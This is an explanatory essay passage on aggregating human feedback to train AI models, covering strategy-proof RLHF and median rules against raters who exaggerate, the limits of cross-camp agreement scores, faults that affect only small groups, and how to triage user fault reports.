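A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting what they want. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) looked for a strategy-proof way to train models on people's choices between answers. They proved that two recent methods for learning from people with different tastes aren't strategy-proof. In the worst case, one rater can make the model trained by one of these methods almost worthless to the group by pretending to care intensely about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone.

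Full protection against strategic feedback can greatly reduce a model's benefit. With *k* raters, any strategy-proof method may in the worst case deliver only 1/*k* of the average benefit that the best possible model would provide, or 1% with 100 raters. This follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting, which implies that a strategy-proof rule must either always follow the same voter's choice or always choose between the same two options. The worst case involves sharply conflicting wishes, so ordinary losses could be much smaller.

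Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate protection. They estimate each rater's preferences separately and, roughly speaking, train the model toward the median for each feature. Suppose five people want a chatbot's warmth set at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 out of 10. The average and the median are both 4. If the person who wants 6 asks for 10, the average rises to 4.8, but the median stays at 4 because it depends only on how many people are on each side of it, so exaggerating doesn't help.

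The guarantee assumes that the developer can adjust each feature independently. That may be unrealistic if, for example, training a model to be warmer also makes it more likely to agree with users. The method also needs many comparisons from each person, and doubling the number of raters requires about four times as many from each of them to keep the guarantee equally strong. A paid panel could provide that many, but users who give a thumbs up or down once a month couldn't. A median also doesn't help if a campaign supplies most of the raters, or if one person can open many accounts.

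### When a fault harms only one group

Some real faults will never win agreement across camps. Suppose the AI that writes up medical appointments often misunderstands an accent that 5% of patients have. Only 30% of those patients approve of its notes, compared with 90% of other patients. If these patients are spread evenly between enthusiasts and skeptics, approval is 87% in both camps, so a cross-camp score would show broad agreement that the product works well.

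Small groups may also have too few raters to get their notes published. X published 7.8% of Greek-script notes, compared with 10.85% of notes overall. Andreou and Sirivianos found that Greek notes typically received about half as many ratings as others. After they adjusted for this, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%, so the low rate was mainly due to a shortage of raters.

Supporters of cross-camp rules can answer that developers should use them for measurement and training, but that a single report should be enough to start an investigation. The point about investigations is convincing, because opening one doesn't change the model or publish anything, so a false report wastes only some staff time.

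Agreement across camps works less well for measuring approval, because a cross-camp score doesn't show how many users are satisfied. In the first example, if camp A really makes up 80% of users, camp A's favorite answer satisfies 79% of all users and the compromise satisfies 70%, but the cross-camp rule still ranks the compromise higher. That may be a good way to choose between answers about abortion or gun control, but a developer who wants to know the approval rate should ask a random sample of users.

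Using the rule in training could do harm when one camp is mistaken. If many people in one camp reject a correct statement about vaccines, a vague answer could earn a higher reward than an accurate one, so developers would need a separate reward for accuracy. They should also turn each confirmed fault into a test that every later version has to pass. Otherwise, the accent problem could return while the model's cross-camp score stays high.

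There may also be too many reports to investigate, as in the earlier example of a team that received 1,000 a day and could check 100. If the team always starts with the reporters who have the best records, it may never check reports from newcomers or people with unusual problems. The team could instead choose 20 of its 100 daily checks at random. Each report would then have at least a 2% chance of being checked, and a fault that 50 people had reported would have about a 64% chance of being checked at least once. A fault that only one person had reported would still probably go unnoticed, so staff should read any report of serious harm, whatever the sender's record.
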